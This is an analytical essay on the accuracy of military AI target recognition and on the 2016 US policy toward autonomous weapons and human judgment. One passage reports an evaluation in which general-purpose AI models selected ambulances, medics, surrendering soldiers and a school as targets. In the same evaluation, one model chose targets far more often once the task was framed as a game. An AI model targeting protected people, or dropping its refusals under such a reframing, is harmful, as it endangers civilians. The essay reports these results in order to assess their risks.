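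These two accounts may not conflict. "Accuracy" of 80 percent could mean that the software correctly labeled four in five of the objects it examined, which is possible even if most of its alerts were false. The trials may also have covered different places and versions of the software. Without the number of false alarms, nobody can tell whether the accounts conflict.

The US Air Force has described a more dramatic failure, which Air Force Times dates to 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program did well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", said Major General Daniel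 Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy.

Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence stayed at 90 percent. Recognition software usually gives each label a confidence score, and users read 90 percent as a nine in ten chance that the label is right. That reading is correct only if engineers have calibrated the scores against results in similar conditions. Here roughly one in four labels was right, so an officer who accepted only high-scoring labels would still have accepted mostly wrong ones.

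The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's account, soldiers using various kinds of imagery could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while the figure for Maven was closer to 60 percent, and 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the same report on DeepLearning.AI, gives the 84 and 60 percent figures for "objects" rather than tanks, and identifies the people as analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

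The soldiers did better in this comparison, but it leaves out false alarms and how well the soldiers did in snow. Suppose both searched the road with 10,000 vehicles and both wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. The soldiers' precision would be about 30 percent and Maven's about 23 percent, a modest difference. If the soldiers raised false alarms only a tenth as often, their precision would be about 81 percent. The false-alarm rate could therefore matter more than the figures usually quoted. These figures are also little guide to what software and analysts can achieve together, which is how the military uses Maven.

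### What has improved since 2025

The clearest improvement has been in the supply of realistic training data, especially in Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) describes how Ukraine trained publicly available AI models on its own footage of the war. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study behind the article, found that the resulting systems often needed only one or two drones per target, compared with eight or nine before. This is a large gain, but the number of drones needed depends on steering and jamming as well as recognition, and a drone that steers accurately can still hit a misidentified target.

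Retraining has also become quicker, at least in demonstrations. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin used an F-35 fighter to test software that identifies the sources of radio and radar signals and shows the pilot the result. According to SlashGear's *Lockheed Martin Tests Fighter Jet AI To Spot Enemies Humans Can't See*, engineers on the ground labelled signals that were new to the software, retrained it in minutes and sent the new version back to the aircraft within one mission planning cycle. Lockheed, which makes the aircraft, says that the software resolved ambiguities about which emitter was which, but its claim doesn't include an error rate. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) noted that good training data is scarce because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do.

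ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that a US Army research centre trained software to spot camouflaged objects in poor conditions, using images from a range of environments, and then adapted it with an operational unit. Soldiers' feedback is useful, particularly about false alarms, which irritate them. The article gives no detection rate, and a live flight test in Arizona was still to come.

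Recognition on board small drones appears to lag behind recognition on satellite images. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an attempt to move Maven's algorithms onto drones that would look for Chinese warships. Manson said the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and that officials had shown this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025, but that overall automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". She attributed this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many different aircraft, so the failure can't be blamed on the algorithms alone.

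The most detailed recent evaluation tested general-purpose models rather than military ones. Vals AI, an American company that tests AI models, gave 14 of them about 200 camera views from a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine, along with real drone footage from YouTube. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, some models repeatedly targeted civilian vehicles, ambulances and medics treating the wounded. They also failed to recognise that journalists in press vests and soldiers who had laid down their weapons were protected. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* reports that models also targeted wounded soldiers.

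Vals AI cautions that the study doesn't measure targeting accuracy in real combat, and that these models are too slow to run on an attacking drone. Kimi K3.1 Pro chose at least one target in 79 percent of the drone trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 percent, but these figures can include legitimate targets, so they are not error rates. A model that refuses the task also makes no misidentifications. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 6 to 92 percent when the researchers described the task as a computer game, presumably because it refused less often, not because its ability to recognise an ambulance changed.

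Some of the newest evidence is therefore about models that the Pentagon may not use for recognition, while there are few public results for the systems it does use. Fast adoption makes this harder to fix, because an evaluation that takes six months may describe a model the military has already replaced. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires adopting leading AI models within 30 days of release, and a new board can waive testing requirements that aren't set in law, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

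### Unfamiliar places and weather

Recognition software learns by adjusting itself until its labels match those people have given to thousands of pictures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Nobody tells the software which features of a vehicle matter, so if nearly every vehicle in the pictures stands on pale sand, it may learn to identify vehicles partly by the contrast between a dark shape and a pale background. It will then recognise vehicles well in new pictures from the same desert but badly in pictures from a forest.

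Maven has had this problem repeatedly. According to the same review, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against dense green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Software trained only on intact tanks may not recognise a wrecked one, though a person usually can. Users may also want the software to label wrecks differently from intact tanks, since there is little point in striking a wreck again.

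Engineers can often repair a particular failure. Manson described how the Americans supporting Ukraine in early 2022 gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. Such retraining could help in a long war in one place, but it comes after the failure, and in this case the column happened to provide plenty of tanks to photograph. In May 2026, GZERO Media (2026) still listed the failure of algorithms outside the environment they were trained in as one of the technology's limits.

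Armies' image collections are also uneven. A company developing driverless cars can send a vehicle out to film more pedestrians in the rain. The Pentagon has a great deal of overhead imagery, but it cannot arrange to photograph a new Russian or Chinese missile launcher from every angle it needs. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, similarly says that training requires images of a tank from different angles and of explosions on thermal cameras. Some developers fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones. These can show a launcher in snow when no such photograph exists, but if the artist or program puts the launcher's hot engine in the wrong place, the software will learn that mistake.

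Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls software brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, says that earlier software's sensitivity to weather, lighting and terrain strengthened a belief that only human analysts could reliably interpret complex scenes. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) asked for systems whose users could easily determine whether they were working within their "envelope of competence". Users could not have determined this from the confidence score of the Air Force's program, which stayed high well outside that envelope. A separate check that compares the new scene with the training pictures might give better warning, provided that it detects the differences the program misses.

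### Small, hidden and false targets

An object must cover enough of the picture for its shape to be visible. If each pixel covers ten centimetres of ground, a truck ten metres long and two and a half metres wide fills about 2,500 pixels. If each pixel covers half a metre, the truck fills about 100, which may be enough to show that it's a vehicle but not what it is carrying. At that resolution, a person seen from above fills about one pixel. Flying lower or zooming in restores the detail, but flying lower brings the drone closer to enemy fire, and zooming in shrinks the area it can search.

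Trees, nets and roofs hide parts of a target's shape, so the software must classify it from what remains visible. Lowering the score required for an alert will find some hidden launchers, but it will also flag more lorries under trees. This setting affects how many mistakes endanger soldiers, who may face an undetected launcher, and how many endanger civilians, though engineers often present it as a technical choice.

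Deception is worse than bad weather because the enemy chooses it to exploit the software's weaknesses. An opponent who discovers that a detector identifies launchers by a long tube on eight wheels can put plastic pipes on farm trailers and cover the real launchers' tubes with crates, causing both false alarms and missed launchers. Simpson's episode prompted Defense One to warn that an adversary could also mislead software by spoofing its data. Any accuracy figure from before the enemy adapts may then be out of date, even if the test was a good one.

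Decoys can fool human analysts too, and armies have used dummy tanks since long before computers could recognise them. But an analyst may notice that the dummies have left no tracks in the mud, or that no fuel truck has visited them for a week. Software can learn to look for such signs if someone has collected examples, though the opponent can then fake the tracks by driving a tractor around the dummies.

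### The right object in the wrong place

Software can recognise a launcher correctly but miscalculate its position, so that a missile hits the farmhouse next to it. A drone usually works out a target's coordinates from its own position, the direction of its camera and a map of the ground's height. If the camera's recorded direction is off by one degree to the side, a target three kilometres away will appear about 50 metres from its true position. If the camera is pointing 30 degrees below the horizontal, a one-degree error in that angle shifts the calculated point about 100 metres nearer or farther. Jamming satellite navigation can add an error in the drone's own position.

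Delay is another source of error. A truck driving at 20 kilometres an hour travels about 330 metres in a minute, so coordinates that were correct when the software raised the alert may be useless by the time somebody reads them. This is partly why the American targeting packages for Ukraine that Kraus describes often included an elevation and a time stamp along with the location. A test that scores only whether the software labelled a picture correctly would count all of these cases as successes.

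A seeker in the missile's nose can correct some location errors by detecting the launcher again as the missile approaches, but it may also lock onto the wrong object. If the launcher has left and a bus has stopped in its place, a weapon that goes to fixed coordinates will hit the bus. A seeker may reject the bus as a target or misidentify it as the launcher.

### Buildings whose use has changed

The software may identify a building's shape and location correctly while the information about who uses it is wrong. A warehouse looks much the same from above after an army has moved out and a charity has moved in, so targeting staff rely on records of what each building is for. Those records go out of date without any warning on the screen, where an entry that was correct in 2015 can look exactly like one from last week.

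In February 2026 an American air strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Albeu cites Bloomberg's reporting that outdated intelligence and overreliance on Maven Smart System contributed to the strike. The school stands next to a military compound, but a wall has separated the two for years.

Vals AI tested whether more recent pictures would help. It gave models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children in a playground, and asked them to mark or list military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building in 69 percent of the ordinary trials. Results differed considerably between manufacturers. The request may have encouraged mistakes, because asking for military targets implies that there are some, and the compound next door made the guess plausible. But a targeting officer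 would probably ask much the same question. The result suggests that replacing an old record with a new picture won't help much if the software doesn't recognise a playground as a sign of a school.

The remedy depends on the error. If a database lists a school as a barracks, better recognition software won't correct the record. Someone has to date the records, check them against other sources and look for signs of civilian use as deliberately as for signs of military use. Even with those records corrected, the software can still flag as a target a school that isn't in the database.

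### Judging a person's status

Recognising a rifle does not establish that soldiers may lawfully attack the man carrying it. Other facts matter too, and some have visible signs, such as a press vest, raised hands or a stretcher. The models that Vals AI tested made mistakes about people showing signs of this kind, but an evaluator can at least identify such mistakes by looking at the same image.

Membership of a secret group has no outward sign, so software has to infer it from a person's behaviour and contacts. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme searched mobile phone records for possible al-Qaeda couriers. It treated habits such as swapping SIM cards in the same handset as indications of covert activity. A courier might swap cards to avoid surveillance, but a trader might do it to get cheaper calls in two regions, and brothers might do it because they share a phone. Even accurate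 records of a swap are therefore weak evidence of the reason for it.

The problem is worse when targets are rare, as it was with the launchers. Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 1,000 belong to an armed group. Software that finds 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will list about 900 members and 10,000 other people, a precision of about 8 percent. Adding a second source, such as a list of whom each person calls, helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first source's, and they often won't be. A doctor, shopkeeper or journalist in the group's neighbourhood may meet its members through work, which can make both their contacts and their movements look suspicious.

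Nobody can be sure that the real figure in such a case is 8 percent, because measuring precision requires knowing who the members are. Engineers testing a launcher detector can park 50 launchers and several thousand lorries on a range and count the mistakes. Even then, it takes effort to establish what happened, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has called for better tools to reconstruct "ground truth" from each test mission. Engineers testing software that identifies secret fighters cannot assemble a representative sample of them, so they have to use people who have already been captured or identified, who may behave differently from those still hiding. If some of those identifications were wrong, software that repeats the errors will still score well.

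A strike rarely reveals whether the software identified its target correctly. The wreck of a launcher is usually still recognizable, but a dead man in ordinary clothes may have been a fighter, a fighter's relative or a passer-by. If soldiers spare a man the software flagged and he never attacks anyone, he may be innocent or may have been waiting for an opportunity. Investigators are even less likely to look into people the software never flagged, so the share of real targets it detects is also unknown.

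People sometimes make these judgments badly without software. Kraus notes that Maven was not involved in the American drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. A member of the Maven team has argued that its algorithms would have saved them. Software might have helped by detecting a child in the yard, which is a recognition task, but it is much less clear that it would have judged better what the adults were doing. To find out how often software misjudges such people, investigators would have to visit strike sites, talk to neighbours and families, and look into a sample of people the software had cleared. Much of this is impossible while the enemy controls the area.

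## What was the US Department of Defense's position in 2016?

In 2016 the Department of Defense did not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Its 2012 directive let commanders use some weapons that select their own targets, mainly to defend ships and bases, and required three senior officials to approve most others. Robert Work, the deputy secretary, said publicly in March that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, but in June a board of advisers urged the department to adopt autonomy faster. Only the directive was binding, and it allowed officials to approve weapons that Work's statement seemed to rule out.

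### The 2012 directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the directive as any country's first announced policy on fully autonomous weapons. The text remained unchanged throughout 2016. The Department of Defense first amended it in May 2017, updating only job titles and references.

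The central rule requires designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who studies a valley and then sends a drone to destroy any missile launcher there has exercised some judgment over the use of force, even without knowing about the truck under the trees. Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the directive's glossary doesn't define, although it defines "operator" and "target selection". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the 2023 revision didn't explain the phrase either.

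Other requirements make the standard more specific. The Department of Defense told engineers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for human input. If the commander expected the drone to search for an hour, it shouldn't still be searching in the afternoon, when farmers use the road. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. These requirements make the weapon more likely to do what the commander intended, but the commander may still know too little about the valley to form a sensible plan.

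### Which weapons needed special approval

The Pentagon could buy and field three classes of weapon through its ordinary procedures:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, whether lethal or not. A missile that steers itself to a truck chosen by an officer belongs here. If the weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle, a lost radio link must not cause it to pick a new target by itself.
- **Supervised autonomous weapons for local defence**, such as the Phalanx gun on a warship. They may protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, but they may not select people as targets.
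- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.** An example is a jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars.

For jamming, the directive allows only "some forms of electronic attack". Its glossary also counts weapons that home in on radar signals as electronic attack. The Israeli Harpy is one of these weapons, but it would not have qualified because it crashes into radars with explosives and may kill the crew.

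The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve all other autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops received them. In the first review, they checked the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second, they required adequate training, a full legal review and evidence that people could exercise appropriate judgment with the finished weapon. If the military urgently needed a weapon, the deputy secretary could waive every requirement except the legal review.

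A drone that hunts for any launcher in a valley would have needed these approvals. So would a gun that guards a base and shoots intruders by itself, because it selects people as targets. The words "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" keep such weapons out of the class exempt from special review, but do not ban them. In 2016, the Defense Science Board also found that the directive contained "no proscriptions" on developing lethal autonomous weapons, only a much more rigorous process of review and approval.

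In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a commentary for a group that campaigns against robotic weapons, Gubrud (2012) went further and argued that the directive set a presumption that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. He quoted its instruction that commanders "shall" use them in accordance with the policy. This reads too much into the instruction, which governs how commanders use such weapons and doesn't oblige them to use any. Senior officials could also refuse a proposal. But Gubrud was right that the directive did not reject autonomous weapons in principle.

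The directive did not apply to mines or to autonomous software for cyberspace operations. An undersea mine that waited for the sound of a warship therefore needed no approval under it, but a drone that waited for the same ship and then fired a guided missile did.

### Work's promise

At a public event with Washington Post columnist David Ignatius on 30 March 2016, Robert Work said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," according to the newspaper's report in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He said the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. He also said the Pentagon hadn't "fully figured out" the issue of autonomous machines.

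A practical reason for the exception is that an attack on a computer network can spread, or a radar can change frequency, before a person has finished reading the warning. The directive already allowed for both of Work's examples, because it excluded cyberspace systems and exempted some jamming from special review.

Work's wording fits the Phalanx less well, because the gun fires real ammunition at incoming missiles and at aircraft, which may have pilots. If "like cyber or electronic warfare" introduced two examples of a wider category, that category could also include defence against fast missiles. But an exception based on speed can then expand as weapons get faster. If an enemy sends drones that find and attack targets in seconds, many more decisions, including decisions to kill, will have to be made faster than humans can react. Work's exception would have been firmer if he had limited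 it by the kind of harm a machine could do.

Work expected some rivals to make a different choice. He said American forces rely heavily on the decisions of their troops, whereas "authoritarian regimes" might like weapons that act independently because they would leave control in the hands of a few leaders. This is plausible, since a ruler who distrusts his officers has reason to want weapons that need fewer of them. But such a ruler may also distrust a weapon that could attack the wrong target without his approval. Work's guess about motives is not evidence that any particular government had decided to build these weapons.

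Ignatius asked how the United States would counter an enemy willing to give robots lethal authority. According to Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons*, Work "danced around" the question. He distinguished assisting soldiers with computers and sensors from altering them genetically, and said that "right now" the Pentagon thought in terms of assistance. He left unclear whether the promise would hold if a rival gained an advantage by giving robots lethal authority.

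It is also unclear which weapons Work had in mind. Hot Air's *How would autonomous weapons systems work?* (2018), a blog post that reproduces part of an article about him, gives his later definition of a true lethal autonomous weapon: one that assesses what is happening on the battlefield and chooses to destroy a particular tank because it identifies it as the command tank. The Harpy makes no such assessment and attacks radars that meet its criteria. Work may not have been using this definition two years earlier, in 2016, but if he was, his promise covered fewer weapons than most listeners would have assumed.

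### Selva's bright line

In January 2016, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's second-highest military officer, spoke about what he called the "terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know with certainty what a machine would do if engineers could build one that had its own intelligence and could kill. He wanted a national and international debate about whether to build such machines. For the moment, he said, he was leaving none of the decisions to the machine.

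The interviewer, Michael O'Hanlon, objected that some weapons already made such decisions. A sea mine can explode when it detects a particular sound, and engineers had proposed small munitions that would loiter above a road and attack anything that looked or sounded like a tank. According to the transcript in the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), Selva replied that these weapons were "robotic, but not intelligent". An engineer writes the rule that tells the weapon which signature to attack, and testers can check that rule. Selva was willing to let a weapon learn for itself what a target looks like and identify one, but in that case a person had to decide whether to attack.

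Under the directive, the need for senior approval depended on whether a person selected the target, while Selva was concerned with whether the machine had learned its own rules. O'Hanlon's loitering munition would probably have needed senior approval however simple its code, because no person would have selected the tank. Software that learns to recognise launchers and marks a truck for an officer needed no special approval, although Selva thought nobody yet knew how to test this kind of software.

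He was too confident about simple weapons. He said that because an engineer knows the signature that triggers a weapon, the consequences are known too. But a mine that explodes at the sound of a certain ship's engine would also sink a passing hospital ship with the same engine, while working exactly as it did in testing. Tests can establish what a weapon responds to, but its users must still find out what else in the area might set it off.

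Selva made a stronger case about testing. He said the Pentagon tests machines until they break, but that this doesn't work for software that learns. He compared the problem to his annual flying test, in which an examiner asks him about the aircraft and then tries to make him break one of the rules he has just explained. He wanted software that could similarly report to testers what it had learned, but said he knew of none. He also worried that learning software would pick up irrelevant lessons, as children do, and that engineers would need a way to remove those lessons.

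Selva returned to the subject on 25 August at the think tank CSIS. Garamone (2016), writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported that the military spent much time checking whether new tools would "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy". Selva called this "a fairly bright line" that the military was not willing to cross. He also said the Pentagon had insisted on not building weapons "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction". He added that machines that could decide to cause harm already existed, though they were not very good.

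This line is less clear than it sounds. A person at least launches almost every weapon, so hardly any weapon is wholly autonomous of human interaction. A general could argue that he had decided to inflict violence when he sent the drone to destroy any launcher in the valley. But Garamone also paraphrases Selva as finding it unacceptable to leave the decision to use deadly force to an on-board computer, even within programmed limits. That would rule out the drone, which Selva's quoted words would allow.

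Selva said that people needed to examine the laws and conventions that might stop anyone from building a completely autonomous weapon, but that "there will be violators", as reported in *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016). He still thought rules would be useful, because without agreed limits nobody could tell when a country was starting to break them. Less than a week later, Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a preemptive ban in a new protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons. Selva's argument is a reply to a common objection to such a ban, that some countries would ignore it, but he had not endorsed one. When a Breaking Defense reporter asked him at CSIS whether the United States should pursue a treaty, he didn't answer directly.

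He was much more enthusiastic about software that sorts reconnaissance data. At the same event he estimated that the military would need eight million imagery analysts to make sense of the commercial satellite pictures it expected over the next 20 years. He wanted machines to show analysts what had changed in the pictures, and people to decide what to do about it.

Carter, by then secretary of defense, made a similar promise at an event with Work and Selva. He said the United States would always have "a human being in charge of the decision about the use of force", according to Air Force Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*. Being in charge of that decision could mean approving each attack or giving the order that starts an autonomous search.

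### The case for faster adoption

The Defense Science Board published its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in June 2016, a few months after Work's promise. The study was advice to the Pentagon, not official policy, and it carries a notice that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's position. It was not a reply to Work or Selva, because the board had finished gathering information in August 2015, before either man made the remarks described here.

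In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board had already found that the military was making too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, partly because operators did not trust uncrewed systems to work as intended. By 2016 the board thought adoption was more urgent, because companies were rapidly improving the technology for their own customers and rivals could buy the results. In its view, the United States could no longer expect to stay ahead simply by having better technology, and would have to put it to military use sooner than others did.

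The board meant two things by speed. Autonomy can shorten a decision, so that American forces act before the enemy has finished reacting to their last move. This might allow a strike on a launcher before it drives back into its tunnel. The Pentagon also had to bring new autonomous systems into service quickly, which might give troops the recognition software this year instead of in five years. These aims can conflict, because operators will act quickly on a machine's advice only if they trust it, and they have less reason to trust software that was tested in a hurry.

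The board thought autonomy offered the most where decisions must be quick, data is plentiful, communications are unreliable, many units must act together, or the mission is dangerous or very long. Some of these conditions also make human oversight harder. A drone's ability to carry on alone is most valuable when jamming cuts its link, but then nobody can see what it is doing or call it back. The directive did not allow semi-autonomous weapons to pick new targets after losing contact. It had no equivalent rule for autonomous weapons, so the three officials would have had to consider this danger when they reviewed one.

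### Why people might not trust the machines

Lack of trust was the main obstacle. The board treated it as a problem of engineering as well as persuasion, and identified several barriers to trust.

The machine may use different sensors from the people working with it and reach its conclusions differently. An officer might see a timber lorry in a daylight picture, for example, while the software relies mostly on a radar echo. The machine may also fail to detect that its battery is low, that someone is feeding it false satellite-navigation signals, or that it is working in conditions its designers never considered.

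People may be unable to see what an autonomous system is doing, predict what it will do next, or redirect it. Afterwards, they may have no reliable record of why it acted. The board wanted these systems to keep a permanent and comprehensible record of their reasoning. It also wanted people or other machines to be able to step in when something goes wrong, "as it will sooner or later".

A person may also not realise that a machine is set to do something different from what they intend. This happened in many of the airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation. The pilots might be following the approach path down to the runway while the flight computer was set to abandon the landing and climb away. Poor controls make such a conflict harder to resolve in time.

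Finally, a system that learns will need new tests, because its behavior may change after it passes the first ones. An enemy could cause some of that change by showing it misleading examples. The board wanted testing to continue throughout the system's life, with independent "red teams" looking for weaknesses as an enemy would. The directive also required new tests after changes to a weapon, but deciding when to retest is harder for a weapon that changes every time it is used than for one that engineers update twice a year.

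The board acknowledged a weakness in its proposals for human intervention. People are bad at suddenly taking over a complicated task from a machine, particularly if they were busy with something else. An operator with a working stop button may therefore not understand the problem soon enough to press it. To help, the board suggested that machines should explain what they are doing and why.

### In the loop and on the loop

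The board also compared two kinds of human oversight. In the board's account, a person in the loop confirms the machine's ordinary actions and refuses any outside its design limits or the agreed mission. A person on the loop leaves ordinary actions to the machine and, when needed, steps in to allow actions outside those limits.

Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack launchers north of a river. The drone finds one on the north bank and another just south of the river. An officer in the loop would confirm the northern strike and refuse the southern one. An officer on the loop would not have to approve the northern strike, but could permit the southern one if it seemed worthwhile.

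"On the loop" usually emphasises a person's power to stop an attack, but the board's diagram emphasises the power to permit more of them. This makes the weapon more flexible but changes what the officer pays attention to. If the northern launcher is really a timber lorry, the officer may be so busy considering the southern request that nobody looks at the lorry. The board did reserve for people the power to change the limits of the mission or the rules of engagement.

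Its summary of the directive also contains a mistake. It says a person can end a supervised autonomous weapon's engagement "with the exception of time-critical attacks" on platforms or installations. In the directive, these attacks are the situations in which commanders may use such weapons without special approval. A person must still be able to intervene during them, so the Navy had to give sailors a way to stop the Phalanx.

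### Did the board endorse weapons with nobody in the loop?

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Study Urges ‘Immediate Action’ On Thinking Weapons; VCJCS Selva Cautious* asked whether the United States should build "Terminators", weapons without a human in the loop, and reported that the board's "unequivocal answer" was yes. As evidence, the article cited the board's statement that the Pentagon must accelerate its use of autonomy.

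That statement covers far more than weapons, because the board also counted software that plans deliveries, searches databases or detects credit-card fraud as autonomy. It wrote that the overwhelming majority of potential military uses were non-lethal. Most of its ten proposed projects involved work such as cyber defence, logistics, clearing sea mines and processing sensor data on board an aircraft. The board also thought that most autonomous combat systems would and should act under a field commander's direct oversight.

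Some evidence supports the article's reading. In its introduction, the board invites readers to imagine secret networks of smart mines and undersea craft that could close an area of sea to ships while distinguishing fishing boats from warships. Such a network would have to choose its own targets, since the point is to leave it in place without people nearby. One of the ten projects would use undersea craft for offensive mining. A person who is only "on the loop", as the board uses the term, does not approve ordinary attacks.

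The board therefore seems to have accepted that some weapons would select targets without a person in the loop, subject to the reviews in the directive. It did not argue for removing people from lethal decisions generally. Its report is not unequivocal, since it discusses at length why people might not trust these systems.

The board also quoted the June 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which states that no specific rule in the law of war forbids or limits autonomous functions that help people to operate weapons. The manual argues that autonomy can even help soldiers to obey the law. A homing munition may hit a military target more precisely and harm fewer people nearby, and a munition that destroys itself after a set time is less likely to injure a civilian later. Both are useful kinds of automation, but neither requires a machine to work out whether something is a lawful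 target, so they don't show that a drone can be trusted to tell a launcher from a timber lorry. Even a weapon that no specific rule prohibits must meet the general requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

In April 2016, governments met in Geneva for a week of UN expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Meier's opening statement for the United States supported further discussion (Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*). Campaigners and many governments wanted weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but the United States preferred the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, reported that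 the American delegation argued no single standard would fit every weapon, and that critics replied that the boundaries of the American standard were unclear.

The delegation also wanted countries to review new weapons thoroughly. In a statement on a US mission page that also lists Wood's *Remarks at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the United States stressed that by weapons review it meant more than a legal review. This matches the directive, under which officials also examine testing, training and controls. At the end of the week, governments recommended setting up a formal group of experts but did not agree on a standard for human involvement.

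The United States explained its preference more clearly in a later paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It argued that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, a person needs to make a sound decision about using force, and the weapon needs to carry it out reliably, but the person does not necessarily need to control the weapon at every moment.

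A gun crew controls an ordinary artillery shell until they fire it, and then nobody can steer it. A homing missile steers itself, so a machine makes more of the decisions in flight, but it is more likely to hit the launcher the crew meant to hit. A rule that measured control by how much of the work a person did might favour the shell, even though the missile carries out the crew's intention better and may endanger fewer people. Similarly, a ship's captain can exercise judgment over the Phalanx by checking which friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby before deciding when to switch it to automatic, even though nobody controls each shot.

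The weakness of this argument is that an intention can be too general. "Destroy any launcher in this valley" is an intention, and a drone that hits a launcher parked beside a school has carried it out. But the commander never weighed the danger to the children against the value of destroying that launcher. Defenders of the American standard can reply that a commander with good judgment would have checked for schools first, or sent the drone for ten minutes instead of six hours. This reply works if conditions in the valley change slowly. If families are fleeing along the road, the commander cannot know before the launch where they will be when the drone attacks.

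The word "appropriate" is also convenient for the officials who apply it. They can sensibly require more human involvement in a wide search on land than in the defence of a ship. But they also decide what is appropriate, and outsiders have no fixed standard for showing that they were wrong. "Meaningful" is similarly vague, so replacing "appropriate" judgment with "meaningful" control would not by itself tell commanders how much they need to know before an attack.

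### How the statements compare

The American statements differed in what they allowed and in how much force they had:

| Statement | Could a machine choose a target and attack it with lethal force? | Main condition or exception | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 text | Yes | Senior approval, except for supervised local defence that does not select people | Binding inside the Pentagon |
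| Selva, January | Not if it had learned to recognise the target by itself | He treated weapons with fixed, tested rules separately | Spoken remark |
| Work, March | No | Things faster than human reaction time | Spoken remark |
| US delegation, April | It offered no single rule for every weapon | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Diplomatic position |
| Defense Science Board, June | Yes, after rigorous review | Only people may change the mission's limits or the rules of engagement | Advice |
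| Selva, August | No, if the weapon removed the human decision to inflict violence | He did not specify when a person must make that decision | Spoken remark |

Work's promise permitted less than the directive. The clearest difference concerns the drone that hunts for launchers in the valley. Three officials could approve it under the directive but not under Work's promise, taken at face value, because the drone would select what to destroy and there would usually be time to ask a person. Both allowed automatic jamming. The directive plainly allowed the Phalanx too, while Work's promise allowed it only if the exception for speed extended to guns.

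All of these statements would have allowed software to label the truck a launcher and recommend it to an officer as a target, because the officer would have kept the authority to kill.

The directive bound every part of the Department of Defense, including the military services and commanders in the field. But it was an internal policy, not a law or treaty, so the department could change it, and the deputy secretary could waive most of the review in an emergency. Work made his promise in an interview, so it was not binding, and the Pentagon did not add it to the amended directive issued in May 2017. As deputy secretary, Work could have refused to grant waivers, but he left office that year, and his remarks would not have bound his successor.

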